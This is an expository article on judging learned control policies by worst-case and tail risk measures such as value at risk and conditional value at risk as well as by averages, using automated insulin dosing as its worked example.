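# Evaluating learned control policies by their worst outcomes as well as their average

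## Learned control policies and what an average leaves out

A control policy is a rule that picks the next action from the observations made so far. A thermostat that switches the heating on below 19 degrees follows a simple one. In a learned control policy, a computer program finds the rule by trial and error in a simulator or from records of earlier decisions, rather than a person writing it. Engineers and medical researchers have tried such policies on chemical reactors, robots, ventilators and drug doses, and they usually judge a policy by its average score over many trial runs. But two policies with the same average can fail at very different rates and with very different severity, which matters a good deal when the action is injecting a drug. Researchers have studied how to measure these differences using mathematical theory, simulator experiments, patient records and trials in people.

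### A loop that doses insulin

People with type 1 diabetes cannot produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, describe automated insulin delivery as a feedback loop in which a sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm decides on a dose, and a pump delivers it. The sensor then measures how the glucose level has changed, and the cycle repeats.

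Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, used a learned policy to control insulin doses for simulated patients. The policy acts every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Its input is the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses, 48 of each, and its output is the size of the next dose. It receives no meal announcements, so a meal shows up only as a rise in the readings. A schedule would fix the day's doses in advance, whereas a policy gives a different dose if lunch comes late. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) make this distinction for control problems generally in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*.

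Delay makes the problem hard. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags behind blood glucose by 5 to 15 minutes according to an older review, *Coming of age*. Rapid-acting insulin then takes 10 to 15 minutes to start working and one to two hours to peak, according to Al-Dhaleai and colleagues, and it keeps acting for three to five hours. By the time a dose peaks, the policy has made another 12 to 24 decisions. If it responds to every rising reading with a large dose, the doses accumulate, and an insulin-only pump can stop delivering but cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. Some automated systems give larger doses when glucose rises quickly, to make up for the delay, but *The ‘Designer’ Artificial Pancreas* says this raises the risk of low glucose.

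Learned controllers are new to this loop. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues judge that these controllers still need safety validation and long-term clinical evidence, and that in the near term they may make proven control methods more efficient rather than replace them.

### Low glucose and high glucose

Too much insulin and too little insulin do harm on different timescales. *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (American Diabetes Association Professional Practice Committee, 2024) defines hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, as below 70 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre). Below 54 mg/dL, the brain starts to run short of fuel and the person has to act at once. A severe episode requires someone else's help to recover from and can progress to seizure, coma or death. A low can also lead to injury through a fall or a car crash. The advice for treating a low is to eat 15 grams of carbohydrate, then check glucose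 again after 15 minutes.

Most of the damage from high glucose develops over years, in the eyes, kidneys and nerves. The main evidence for type 1 diabetes is the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, which randomised people to intensive or standard treatment. Intensive treatment cut the development and progression of these complications by 50 to 76%, and the benefit persisted over two decades of follow-up. But too little insulin can also cause diabetic ketoacidosis, an acid build-up in the blood that develops over hours to days and can kill, so a policy cannot ensure safety simply by withholding insulin.

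For a long time clinicians summarised a patient's glucose with an average. The A1C blood test reflects mean glucose over two to three months, and it tracks long-term complications well, but it does not show lows or swings. A person whose glucose stays near 154 mg/dL has the same average as one who spends half the time at 54 and half at 254. On the committee's conversion table, that average corresponds to an A1C of 7%, at the edge of the usual goal.

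Continuous sensors made better summaries possible. *Time in range* is the share of time that glucose lies between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and *time below range* is the share below 70. According to the review *Time in range*, researchers reported such figures in various ways before a 2017 consensus fixed the main range, so studies could not be compared. The American committee's goals for most adults are more than 70% of time in range, less than 4% below 70 mg/dL and less than 1% below 54. For older adults, it relaxes the first goal to 50% and tightens the limit on time below 70 to 1%, about 15 minutes a day, because a low is more dangerous to them than a moderate high. A German-language guideline, *Diabetes technology (Update 2026)*, keeps the same range and 70% goal.

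Time below range distinguishes the two people in the example, but it doesn't show how that time is distributed. Over ten days, 4% below range could mean just under an hour every day or a single stretch of more than nine hours.

### Episodes, returns and costs

An *episode* is one complete run of a policy. In Fox and colleagues' tests it lasts ten simulated days, or 2,880 decisions. At each step the policy earns a reward, a number that the researchers design to express what they want. Fox and colleagues took a published risk score for glucose and put a minus sign in front of it; on that score 70 mg/dL is as bad as 280, so the asymmetry between lows and highs is already built in. Many researchers also keep a separate count of harm or rule-breaking, called cost. For insulin it could be one point for every reading below 70 mg/dL. Adding up over the $T$ steps of an episode gives the *return* $R$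 and the episode's *cost* $C$:

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t, \qquad C = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t .$$

A *safety budget* $d$ is the most cost the designers will accept in an episode. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses simulated robots on tasks of up to 1,000 steps, with a budget of 25. In some tasks, the robot incurs a cost of one for each step on which it breaks a speed limit. The budget applies to the whole episode, so a robot can speed for 25 steps and still be within it.

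The totals vary between runs of the same policy because the meals and the sensor errors vary. The *outcome distribution* gives the probability of each possible return or cost under a given policy.

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train such a policy. Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, describe it as learning from trial and error with delayed feedback: nobody supplies the correct dose, and the program has to work out from later rewards which earlier actions were good. It adjusts the policy, step by step, towards actions that led to more reward. Where there is a safety budget, the standard target is

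$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d ,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the expected value, the mean over the outcome distribution. Both halves of the target are means. Tetteh and Fleming give a small example of what this allows. A policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten has a mean cost of 10. It meets the budget of 25 comfortably, although one episode in ten overshoots it fourfold.

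The same arithmetic applies to insulin dosing. Suppose blood glucose is below 70 mg/dL for 1% of every ten-day run under policy A, or about two and a half hours. Under policy B, it is never that low in nine runs out of ten, but is below 70 mg/dL for 10% of the tenth, or 24 hours. Both policies average 1%, well within the clinical goal of 4%, but a doctor who saw the individual runs would not call them equally safe.

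Training does not necessarily distinguish between A and B either. A common method subtracts a penalty $\lambda(\mathbb{E}[C]-d)$ from the expected return and raises the multiplier $\lambda$ while the estimated mean cost is over the budget $d$. The update to $\lambda$ depends only on the mean excess, so two policies with equal mean cost produce the same update even if they distribute that cost differently over episodes. Bloor and colleagues, writing for chemical engineers, say that constraints that hold only in expectation are typically insufficient for most engineering systems.

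### Why the mean became the usual score

Training aims at expected return, so the mean is the natural check on whether training worked. The mean also takes relatively few episodes to estimate, because every episode contributes to it. With $n$ independent episodes, its standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single episode's result. Only about ten of every hundred episodes fall in the worst tenth, so an estimate of the average result there has far fewer episodes to draw on.

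The deeper reason is that means add up. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the terms depend on one another, and reinforcement learning leans heavily on this. Write $V^{\pi}(s)$ for the expected future reward when the policy $\pi$ starts from situation $s$. Then, in the form that Yu and colleagues present,

$$V^{\pi}(s) = r(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V^{\pi}(s') .$$

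The first term is the immediate reward. The sum runs over the possible next situations $s'$ and weights the value of each by its probability. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. Fox and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward one day ahead counts for about 6% of an immediate one. With this equation, the program can evaluate a dose at noon from the reward over the next five minutes plus its current estimate of the value of the situation at 12:05, without waiting ten days for the episode to finish.

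Measures of the worst outcomes, such as conditional value at risk (the average over the worst fraction of outcomes), cannot be broken down by day as easily as the mean can. A ten-day run can be among the worst tenth of runs without each of its days being among the worst tenth of days, since a bad Monday may well precede an ordinary Tuesday. The mean is therefore easier to use when training a policy, but this advantage has little to do with what a patient would want to know before wearing the pump.

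### Where the variation comes from

An outcome distribution means little unless the evaluation states what varied to produce it. An evaluation can mix up to four sources of variation, which call for different remedies: chance within an episode, differences between patients, randomness in training, and uncertainty about whether the simulator is accurate.

The most familiar source of variation is chance within an episode. Even with the same policy and the same patient, meal times and sensor errors differ from one episode to the next. Fox and colleagues ran each trained policy through 100 independent ten-day episodes to capture this. Running more episodes measures the variation more precisely but does not reduce how much of it the patient experiences.

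The 30 virtual patients in that experiment (each a set of physiological parameters in a simulator) need from 16 to 60 units of insulin a day. Fox and colleagues trained a separate policy for each patient, but the version they trained from scratch still consistently did badly on one of the adolescents, and an average over all 30 patients largely hides that result.

Training also introduces variation, because it starts from random settings and the same algorithm on the same task yields a different policy each time. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) measured this separately from the variation between repeated runs of one finished policy. They compared algorithms on simulated movement tasks and 60 Atari games, and found that those with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement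 Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) also separates the two kinds of variation. The distinction matters in practice because a patient is treated using one trained policy, not the average of several.

Chance also affects results within a single training run, because the policy keeps changing while it learns. Fox and colleagues found this when choosing which saved version to test. They counted a catastrophic failure whenever glucose fell below 5 mg/dL, a level from which recovery is highly unlikely. When they used the last version from each run, almost half of the test episodes ended in catastrophic failure. When they instead chose the version with the lowest average risk on ten days of validation data, nearly a fifth still did. They then discarded every version that had let glucose drop below 30 mg/dL during validation and chose the lowest average risk among the rest, which reduced the failure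 rate to 0.07%.

The remaining source of uncertainty is whether the simulator is right. Bloor and colleagues distinguish uncertainty inside a known model, such as an unpredictable disturbance, from doubt about whether the model describes reality. Running more episodes does not reduce that doubt, because it only makes the estimate more precise for the simulated system. A wrong simulator can also make a policy look worse than it is. Real people commonly eat when they feel their glucose dropping, but Fox and colleagues' virtual patients never do, so the simulation probably overstates catastrophic failures from low glucose.

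A single figure can combine several of these sources. For a variant that adapts a policy from one patient to another, Fox and colleagues counted 20 catastrophic failures in 9,000 episodes, or 0.22%. They found none in the first five test seeds (the random settings for meals and sensor noise), even though those covered more than 12 years of simulated time. The 9,000 episodes combine 30 patients, three training runs for each patient and 100 episodes per trained policy. A reader cannot tell from the rate alone whether 20 patients each faced a small risk or one patient with one badly trained policy faced a one-in-five chance of catastrophic failure in each ten-day episode.

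## Risk measures: what they calculate and what they mean

A risk measure turns an outcome distribution into a single number. The mean and the worst possible outcome are both risk measures, and engineers and financiers use several others. For the same policy, one measure can show no problem while another shows a clear failure. Under Tetteh and Fleming's 90/10 policy, for example, 90% of episodes cost 0 and the rest cost 100. The mean cost of 10 is within the budget of 25, but the worst outcome exceeds it. We treat these frequencies as exact probabilities for now, to leave out sampling error.

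### Variance and value at risk

The variance is the mean squared distance from the mean, for costs and returns alike:

$$\operatorname{Var}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[(C-\mathbb{E}[C])^2\big].$$

A return above the mean raises the variance as much as a return below it by the same amount. Suppose a policy returns 100 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 in the tenth. Its mean return is 90, its variance is $0.9 \times 10^2 + 0.1 \times 90^2 = 900$, and its standard deviation is 30. A policy that returns 80 in nine episodes and 180 in the tenth has the same mean and standard deviation, but its worst return is 80 instead of 0.

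People often describe the bad end of a distribution as the mean plus some multiple of the standard deviation. This is exact for normally distributed losses. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, a paper on investment portfolios, derive the multiples. For the worst 10%, they are about 1.28 for value at risk and 1.75 for conditional value at risk. Episode costs are seldom normally distributed, though. If a policy mostly does no harm, its costs have a spike at zero and a long tail. For the example policy, the normal formulas give a value at risk of 48 and a conditional value at risk of 63, but the correct values are 0 and 100.

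*Value at risk* (VaR) is the outcome at the edge of the worst fraction α. For costs it is the lowest level that the cost exceeds with probability at most α, and for returns it is the mirror image:

$$\operatorname{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\{z : P(C>z)\le\alpha\}, \qquad \operatorname{VaR}_\alpha(R) = \max\{x : P(R<x)\le\alpha\}.$$

The example policy's cost exceeds 0 in exactly 10% of episodes, so its VaR at α = 0.1 is 0. It would still be 0 if the ten bad episodes cost a million each. If eleven of the hundred episodes were bad instead of ten, VaR would jump to 100. When the probability of a loss is exactly α, as it is here, VaR also depends on which accepted definition is used. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) gives an example of this kind in which one definition sets VaR to the full loss and another sets it to zero.

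A chance constraint limits the probability of crossing a threshold, so it is VaR in another form. "The cost exceeds 25 in at most 10% of episodes" means the same as "VaR at α = 0.1 is at most 25", and the example policy meets this constraint. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, consider such constraints suitable for yes-or-no events like a collision but unsuitable where severity varies, because the result doesn't depend on how far a cost exceeds the threshold.

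### Conditional value at risk

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which many authors call expected shortfall, is the average outcome within the worst fraction α. Line up all outcomes from lowest to highest and write $q(u)$ for the value a fraction $u$ of the way along. CVaR averages these values over the bad end, which is the top for costs and the bottom for returns:

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{0}^{\alpha} q_C(1-u)\,du, \qquad \operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{0}^{\alpha} q_R(u)\,du .$$

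The ten bad episodes make up the example policy's worst tenth, so the policy's CVaR is 100, four times the budget. Tetteh and Fleming call a policy *tail-safe* if its CVaR at α = 0.1 is within the budget. This is much stricter than requiring the mean to be within the budget, but it still permits a single disastrous episode. If nine of the ten worst episodes have zero cost and the tenth has a cost of 250, their average is 25, so the policy is tail-safe.

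When outcomes come in lumps, the worst fraction may end in the middle of one. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, a paper about where to spend a limited number of test runs, use returns of 0, 0.5 and 1 with probabilities 0.04, 0.08 and 0.88. At α = 0.1 the worst tenth takes in all of the 0.04 at return 0. It then needs another 0.06 to be full, which it takes from the 0.08 at return 0.5, leaving 0.02 outside. The average is

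$$\frac{0.04\times 0 + 0.06\times 0.5}{0.1} = 0.3 .$$

Skipping this split gives wrong answers. With VaR at 0.5, the average of all returns strictly below VaR is 0, and the average of all returns at or below it is 0.33. In the 90/10 example, the average of all costs at or above VaR is the overall mean, 10. These shortcuts give the correct CVaR when the distribution is continuous. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021), a study of human and animal planning, defines CVaR as the average below VaR for continuous distributions and points to another formula for discrete ones. The distinction matters in practice because simulated episode costs are often counts, which are discrete.

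Splitting the lump also makes CVaR change continuously with α, as Acerbi and Tasche prove. For the example policy, CVaR is 100 at every α up to 0.1 and $10/\alpha$ after that, so raising α from 0.10 to 0.11 lowers it from 100 to 91. Over the same range, VaR can drop from 100 to 0.

Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula for CVaR that does not need VaR first:

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{s}\Big\{ s + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-s)^+\big]\Big\}, \qquad \operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_{y}\Big\{ y - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-R)^+\big]\Big\}.$$

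Here $(x)^+$ is $x$ if that is positive and 0 otherwise. For costs, CVaR is the lowest value, over all thresholds $s$, of $s$ plus $1/\alpha$ times the average amount by which the cost exceeds $s$. VaR is the lowest threshold that achieves this minimum. For the 90/10 policy, any $s$ between 0 and 100 gives the minimum, $s + 10 \times 0.1 \times (100-s) = 100$, so CVaR is 100 and VaR is 0. For Bourigault and colleagues' returns, the best threshold is $y = 0.5$. The average shortfall below it is $0.04 \times 0.5 = 0.02$, so CVaR is again $0.5 - 0.02/0.1 = 0.3$.

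The formula made CVaR practical to optimise because a program can search over decisions and thresholds together. With a finite set of scenarios, the problem often reduces to linear programming. Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed for simplicity that no single loss value has positive probability. A later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, derives the properties of CVaR for discrete distributions too.

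Notation and sign conventions differ between papers, so anyone comparing them has to check both. Rockafellar and Uryasev write β = 0.9 for the worst 10% and use α for the threshold. Acerbi and Tasche flip the sign of a return so that a loss is positive.

### The entropic measure and the worst-case bound

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, list the *entropic risk measure* among those in common use. It weights outcomes by an exponential function instead of cutting off a tail:

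$$\operatorname{Ent}_\theta(C) = \frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta C}\big], \qquad \operatorname{Ent}_\theta(R) = -\frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\theta R}\big].$$

The parameter θ is positive and sets the aversion to risk. When θ is near 0, the measure is close to the mean plus θ/2 times the variance. As θ grows, the measure approaches the worst outcome. For the 90/10 policy, the measure is 15.9 at θ = 0.01 and 77 at θ = 0.1. Every episode contributes to the measure, but θ has no simple interpretation like "the worst tenth".

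A *worst-case bound* leaves probabilities out altogether. The evaluator states a set $U$ of conditions, for example meals of up to 100 grams of carbohydrate and sensor errors of up to 15%, and asks for the worst result anywhere in it:

$$\operatorname{WC}_U(C) = \max_{\omega\in U} C(\omega), \qquad \operatorname{WC}_U(R) = \min_{\omega\in U} R(\omega).$$

As α shrinks towards 0, CVaR approaches the worst outcome that the distribution allows. A worst-case bound can be even worse if $U$ includes conditions that the distribution leaves out. The bound doesn't account for how likely the worst condition is, and Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car whose only aim was never to crash would stay in the garage. An insulin pump can't avoid risk by doing nothing, because withholding insulin is dangerous too.

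The table shows the measures for four policies with the same mean cost of 10. VaR and CVaR use α = 0.1, the entropic measure uses θ = 0.01, and the worst case is over the outcomes listed.

| Cost per episode | Standard deviation | VaR | CVaR | Entropic | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in every episode | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 in 10% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 30 | 0 | 100 | 15.9 | 100 |
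| 200 in 5% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 44 | 0 | 100 | 27.7 | 200 |
| 1,000 in 1% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 99 | 0 | 100 | 540 | 1,000 |

By VaR, the perfectly steady policy is the riskiest of the four.

### Axioms for a sensible measure

In the late 1990s Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed four conditions for any measure of financial risk, and economists call a measure that meets them *coherent*. For a measure ρ applied to costs, the conditions are:

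- Monotonicity: if $C \le C'$ whatever happens, then $\rho(C)\le\rho(C')$.
- Translation invariance: $\rho(C+a)=\rho(C)+a$ for any fixed amount $a$.
- Positive homogeneity: $\rho(bC)=b\,\rho(C)$ for any $b\ge 0$.
- Subadditivity: $\rho(C+C')\le\rho(C)+\rho(C')$.

Most of the measures above violate at least one of these properties. The mean plus two standard deviations violates monotonicity. It gives 150 for a policy whose cost is 0 or 100 with equal probability and 100 for a policy whose cost is always 100, so it ranks the second policy as less risky even though its cost is never lower. The entropic measure violates positive homogeneity. If the 90/10 policy's cost is the number of five-minute readings below 70 mg/dL, its entropic risk at θ = 0.01 is 15.9 readings, or 79 minutes. Measuring the same cost in minutes with the same θ gives 276 minutes. Evaluators therefore have to choose θ separately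 for each unit.

VaR is not subadditive. Acerbi and Tasche show this with two risky bonds that never default together, and the same arithmetic applies to the days and nights of an insulin trial. Suppose a policy incurs a loss of 100 at night in 7% of runs, a loss of 100 by day in another 7%, and no loss in the rest. At α = 0.1, VaR is 0 for the nights and 0 for the days, but 100 for the whole, because 14% of runs have a loss of 100. An evaluator who checks the nights and days separately would pass both and miss the problem. CVaR is 70 for each part and 100 for the whole, which is less than the sum of 140, so it satisfies subadditivity here. The shortcut of averaging everything at or beyond VaR does not, because it gives 7 for each part and 100 for the whole. VaR does satisfy the axioms when losses are normally distributed, so the fault appears only when outcomes are skewed or concentrated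 at a few values.

Majumdar and Pavone argue that robotics needs axioms of this kind. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and requires each owner to deposit enough money to cover the damage the robot might do. The robot's risk is the size of that deposit. The four conditions are then close to common sense. For example, a robot that always does at least as much damage as another needs at least as large a deposit, and a change of currency should not alter the decision. Majumdar and Pavone add two more conditions. *Comonotone additivity* requires the combined risk of two costs that rise and fall together to equal the sum of their separate risks, and *law invariance* makes the risk depend only on the outcome distribution. CVaR meets all six conditions. They cite a precedent from finance, where the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced VaR with CVaR in its 2014 guidelines on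 market risk.

It is less clear how much of this applies to medicine. Majumdar and Pavone require costs to be in money, but there is no exchange rate between a seizure and an afternoon of mildly high readings. One of their reasons for subadditivity is that one robot can make up for another's failure, which makes sense for a deposit but not for injuries to two people. The example of days and nights gives a better reason that doesn't depend on money, which is that splitting an episode into parts should not make its risk disappear. The axioms rule out VaR and variance, but they don't help in choosing α, because the mean and the worst outcome both satisfy all six.

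### The worst-off tenth

CVaR can also describe groups of people. Choose any group $A$ that accounts for at least a fraction α of all episodes. Acerbi and Tasche prove, in effect, that its mean cost cannot exceed CVaR:

$$\mathbb{E}[C \mid A] \le \operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \quad \text{whenever } P(A)\ge\alpha .$$

CVaR at α = 0.1 is the mean cost for the worst-off tenth, whoever they turn out to be. No other group of that size can have a higher mean cost. If several outcomes tie at the cutoff, the group may include only part of them so that it makes up exactly a tenth.

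CVaR therefore limits the mean cost of any large enough group, including groups nobody has thought to check. Suppose CVaR is 25 over episodes from a representative mix of patients. Then any group that accounts for at least a tenth of the episodes has a mean cost of at most 25, whether it is adolescents, shift workers or people with kidney disease. The mean gives a much weaker guarantee. With a mean of 25 and no negative costs, a group that accounts for a tenth of the episodes could have a mean cost of 250.

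CVaR gives less protection to groups that make up less than a fraction $\alpha$ of the episodes. If costs are never negative, a group that makes up a fraction $g$ can have a mean cost of up to $\alpha/g$ times CVaR. Fox and colleagues' 30 virtual patients included one adolescent on whom their method consistently did badly. In a test with a CVaR of 25, one patient in 30 could have a mean cost of 75.

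An equivalent formula reweights the episodes instead of selecting some of them:

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \max_{w}\ \mathbb{E}[wC] \quad \text{subject to } 0\le w\le \tfrac{1}{\alpha},\ \ \mathbb{E}[w]=1 .$$

At α = 0.1, no episode may count for more than ten times its original share. CVaR is therefore also an upper bound on the mean cost in a different population, provided that no kind of episode is more than ten times as common there as in the test. Majumdar and Pavone connect their whole class of measures to this kind of robustness. It covers changes in the mix of patients or meals already in the test, but not a kind of patient missing from it or a simulator with the wrong physiology.

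The guarantee also depends on what the distribution is taken over. For example, one group of 100 patients might each have a 10% chance of incurring a cost of 100 in any episode, while in another group of 100, ten patients incur that cost in every episode and 90 never do. If the evaluator pools all episodes, CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100 for both groups, because CVaR is law-invariant and so does not depend on which patient each episode came from. If the evaluator first averages each patient's costs over episodes and then takes CVaR across patients, the result is 10 for the first group and 100 for the second. A doctor would want both figures, because in the second group the ten patients need to be found and taken off the pump.

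### When CVaR only repeats the mean

In the table, three quite different policies share a CVaR of 100, and this is no coincidence. Bourigault and colleagues prove that when failures are rarer than α and every success earns the same maximum return $x^*$, CVaR is a linear function of the mean:

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R]-(1-\alpha)\,x^*}{\alpha} \quad \text{if } P(R<x^*)<\alpha .$$

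When episodes return only 0 or 1 and failures make up no more than a fraction α of them, CVaR at level α ranks policies in the same order as the mean. The worst fraction α then contains every failure, and the rest of it is identical successes, so both measures depend only on the failure rate. Suppose a policy returns 0 in 2% of episodes and 1 in the rest. Its mean is 0.98. Its worst tenth contains two failures for every eight successes, so its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.8, which matches the formula $(0.98-0.9)/0.1 = 0.8$. A policy that fails in 3% of episodes has a mean of 0.97 and a CVaR of 0.7, so the gap between the two policies is ten times larger in CVaR than in the mean.

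If the cost is zero in every episode outside the worst fraction α, then $\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\mathbb{E}[C]/\alpha$. Limiting CVaR to 25 at α = 0.1 is then the same as limiting the mean to 2.5, so a designer could get the same effect by tightening the ordinary budget on mean cost.

This result no longer holds when successes can have different returns. A policy that returns 0.97 in every episode has a lower mean than the policy with 2% failures, but its CVaR is 0.97 instead of 0.8, so the two measures rank the policies differently. Whether CVaR adds information therefore depends on what the evaluator scores. Fox and colleagues reduced catastrophic failures to 0.07% of test episodes. If the score were 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, CVaR at α = 0.1 would be 0.7% and would add no information beyond the failure rate. Their glucose risk score varies between runs even without a catastrophic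 failure, so CVaR can change the ranking when it is applied to that score.

A smaller α can distinguish policies that look the same at α = 0.1. At α = 0.01, the last three policies in the table have CVaRs of 100, 200 and 1,000. However, the estimate is far less certain because the tail contains a tenth as many episodes.

### Whole episodes and single steps

All these calculations apply a risk measure once, to the total over an episode. Researchers call this *static* risk. The alternative is *nested* risk, which applies the measure at every step to the risk that remains:

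$$\rho\big(c_0 + \rho(c_1 + \rho(c_2 + \cdots))\big).$$

A risk measure can be applied once to the total return of an episode, or step by step, working backward from the end. The two methods give the same result for the mean, which is why reinforcement learning can work one step at a time, but they can give very different results for CVaR.

Gagne and Dayan show the conflict with a two-decision problem. A first move leads to a return of 2 with probability 0.9 and to a second choice with probability 0.1. The safe option there returns 0 for certain. The gamble returns 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. Someone who plans from the start using CVaR at α = 0.1 prefers the gamble. With the safe option, the worst tenth of outcomes is all zeros, so CVaR is 0. With the gamble, the worst tenth consists of −2 with probability 0.01 and 1 with probability 0.09, which average 0.7. But someone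 who reaches the second choice and calculates CVaR at α = 0.1 from there gets −2 for the gamble and 0 for the safe option, and so abandons the plan, a reversal called *time inconsistency*.

A planner can avoid this in two ways. One is to keep the objective it had at the start and adjust α along the way. Reaching the second choice already puts the planner in the worst tenth of outcomes, so from there it averages over everything that can happen, which is equivalent to α = 1, and takes the gamble. The other way is to use nested CVaR, with α = 0.1 at both decisions. Nested CVaR assigns a value of −2 to both the gamble and the whole plan, so the planner chooses the safe option throughout.

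Nested CVaR is consistent, but it no longer describes the worst tenth of episodes. In this problem, −2 is the average over the worst 1%, a tenth of a tenth, and each further step shrinks that fraction again. In a modified version of the problem, Gagne and Dayan show that nested CVaR leads to accepting a certain loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5. An insulin policy that makes 2,880 decisions in ten days would usually have a nested CVaR close to its worst possible outcome, even at a moderate α. Among these risk measures, the entropic measure is an exception. Its nested and static versions coincide for undiscounted totals because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials.

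Time inconsistency is a serious problem for training. Luo and Delage explain that the CVaR of a whole episode cannot be optimised by optimising CVaR at each step, and that the best policy generally depends on what has happened so far. The threshold formula helps because, for a fixed threshold $y$, the task is to minimise the mean shortfall $\mathbb{E}[(y-R)^+]$, which is an ordinary expected value. However, the policy has to keep track of the return it has collected, and the only reward comes at the end of the episode. A simpler method runs a batch of episodes and learns only from the worst fraction α, so at α = 0.1 it discards 90% of the data.

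None of this affects the evaluation of a finished policy, because its responses are already fixed and there is no plan to abandon. The evaluator runs complete episodes, adds up the cost of each and averages the worst tenth of the totals. Tetteh and Fleming do this with the ten most costly of 100 episodes. They warn against confusing the result with the numbers a training program uses. A *distributional critic*, a learned model that predicts the whole distribution of future cost, typically works with discounted cost from the current situation onwards, whereas their evaluation adds up undiscounted costs over the whole episode.

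The example still shows a possible problem with optimising a policy for static CVaR. After a bad start, the policy may accept a gamble that would look reckless to anyone assessing the situation from that point. A patient who has had three bad days might well object to such a gamble. An evaluator can check for this by also starting test episodes from bad situations and calculating CVaR for those episodes.

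### Could a correct reward make the mean sufficient?

An economist might object that tail measures only compensate for a badly specified reward. If one nine-hour glucose low does more harm than nine separate one-hour lows, the reward should penalize it more than nine times as much as a one-hour low. With the right penalties, the mean already includes all the harm, and CVaR counts some of it twice. For example, the designers could square each episode's cost. The 90/10 policy would then have a mean of 1,000, compared with 100 for the policy whose cost is always 10, so the mean alone would distinguish them.

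Expected-utility theory supports the objection. It shows that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the mean of some utility function. One of these conditions, independence, requires a preference between two options to stay the same when both are mixed in the same proportion with the same third outcome. CVaR violates independence in Gagne and Dayan's problem, where it ranks the certain 0 above the gamble but reverses that ranking when each is mixed with a 90% chance of a return of 2. CVaR is therefore the wrong guide to a decision for someone who accepts independence and knows the right utility function.

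It is hard to know the right utility function. Majumdar and Pavone acknowledge that designers can build in some aversion to risk by reshaping the cost, but warn that this easily becomes "cost function hacking" and can make a robot behave irrationally. Fox and colleagues' results illustrate the difficulty, though not conclusively. Their reward already penalised lows more heavily than highs, yet when they chose among saved policies by average risk alone, nearly a fifth of test episodes still ended in catastrophic failure. The reward may have penalised catastrophes too lightly, or ten days of validation data may have been too short to reveal them, and a designer who sees only the average cannot tell which.

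The usual reward is also narrower than the theory allows, because it adds up a penalty for each step, whereas utility can depend on the whole history of an episode. If every reading below 70 mg/dL loses one point, nine hours below that level in a single night receive the same penalty as one hour on each of nine days. To penalize the long low correctly, the designers have to give the program a record of how long the current low has lasted, or apply the utility function to the episode's total and lose much of the convenience of working step by step.

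Majumdar and Pavone add that expected-utility theory does not match how people choose, particularly when the probabilities are uncertain. This reply is weaker because the theory's defenders mean it as a standard for good decisions, and people do not always decide well.

CVaR is closely related to expected utility. For a fixed threshold $s$, the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula is the mean of a transformed cost, $s + (C-s)^+/\alpha$. At α = 0.1, this treats all costs below $s$ as equal and multiplies any excess above $s$ by ten. CVaR sets the threshold at each policy's own VaR, whereas a utility function would have to use the same threshold for every policy. A designer who can say where serious harm begins may do better to fix the threshold there and use the mean of the transformed cost.

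For evaluation, the best reply is that reporting CVaR does not commit anyone to maximising it. A patient, a doctor and a regulator may each have a different utility function, and the mean of one designer's score cannot serve them all. The mean and CVaR together give them more information than the mean alone, and the full distribution would give them still more. A utility function for one patient also does not settle how to weigh harm to some patients against benefit to others. A mean over patients lets a large benefit for a few cancel out harm to the rest, and someone who rejects that trade-off has a reason to look at the worst-off group even if every individual's score is right.

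### What the choice of α decides

At α = 1, CVaR is the mean, and as α approaches 0 it becomes the worst outcome. Choosing a value in between means judging how large a group must be before its average counts separately. If a million people wore the same pump, α = 0.1 would average outcomes over the worst-off 100,000, and α = 0.01 over the worst-off 10,000. Outcomes outside that group do not count. Within it, harms are weighted by severity times frequency, so a harm to 1% of people counts the same as a harm a tenth as bad to 10%.

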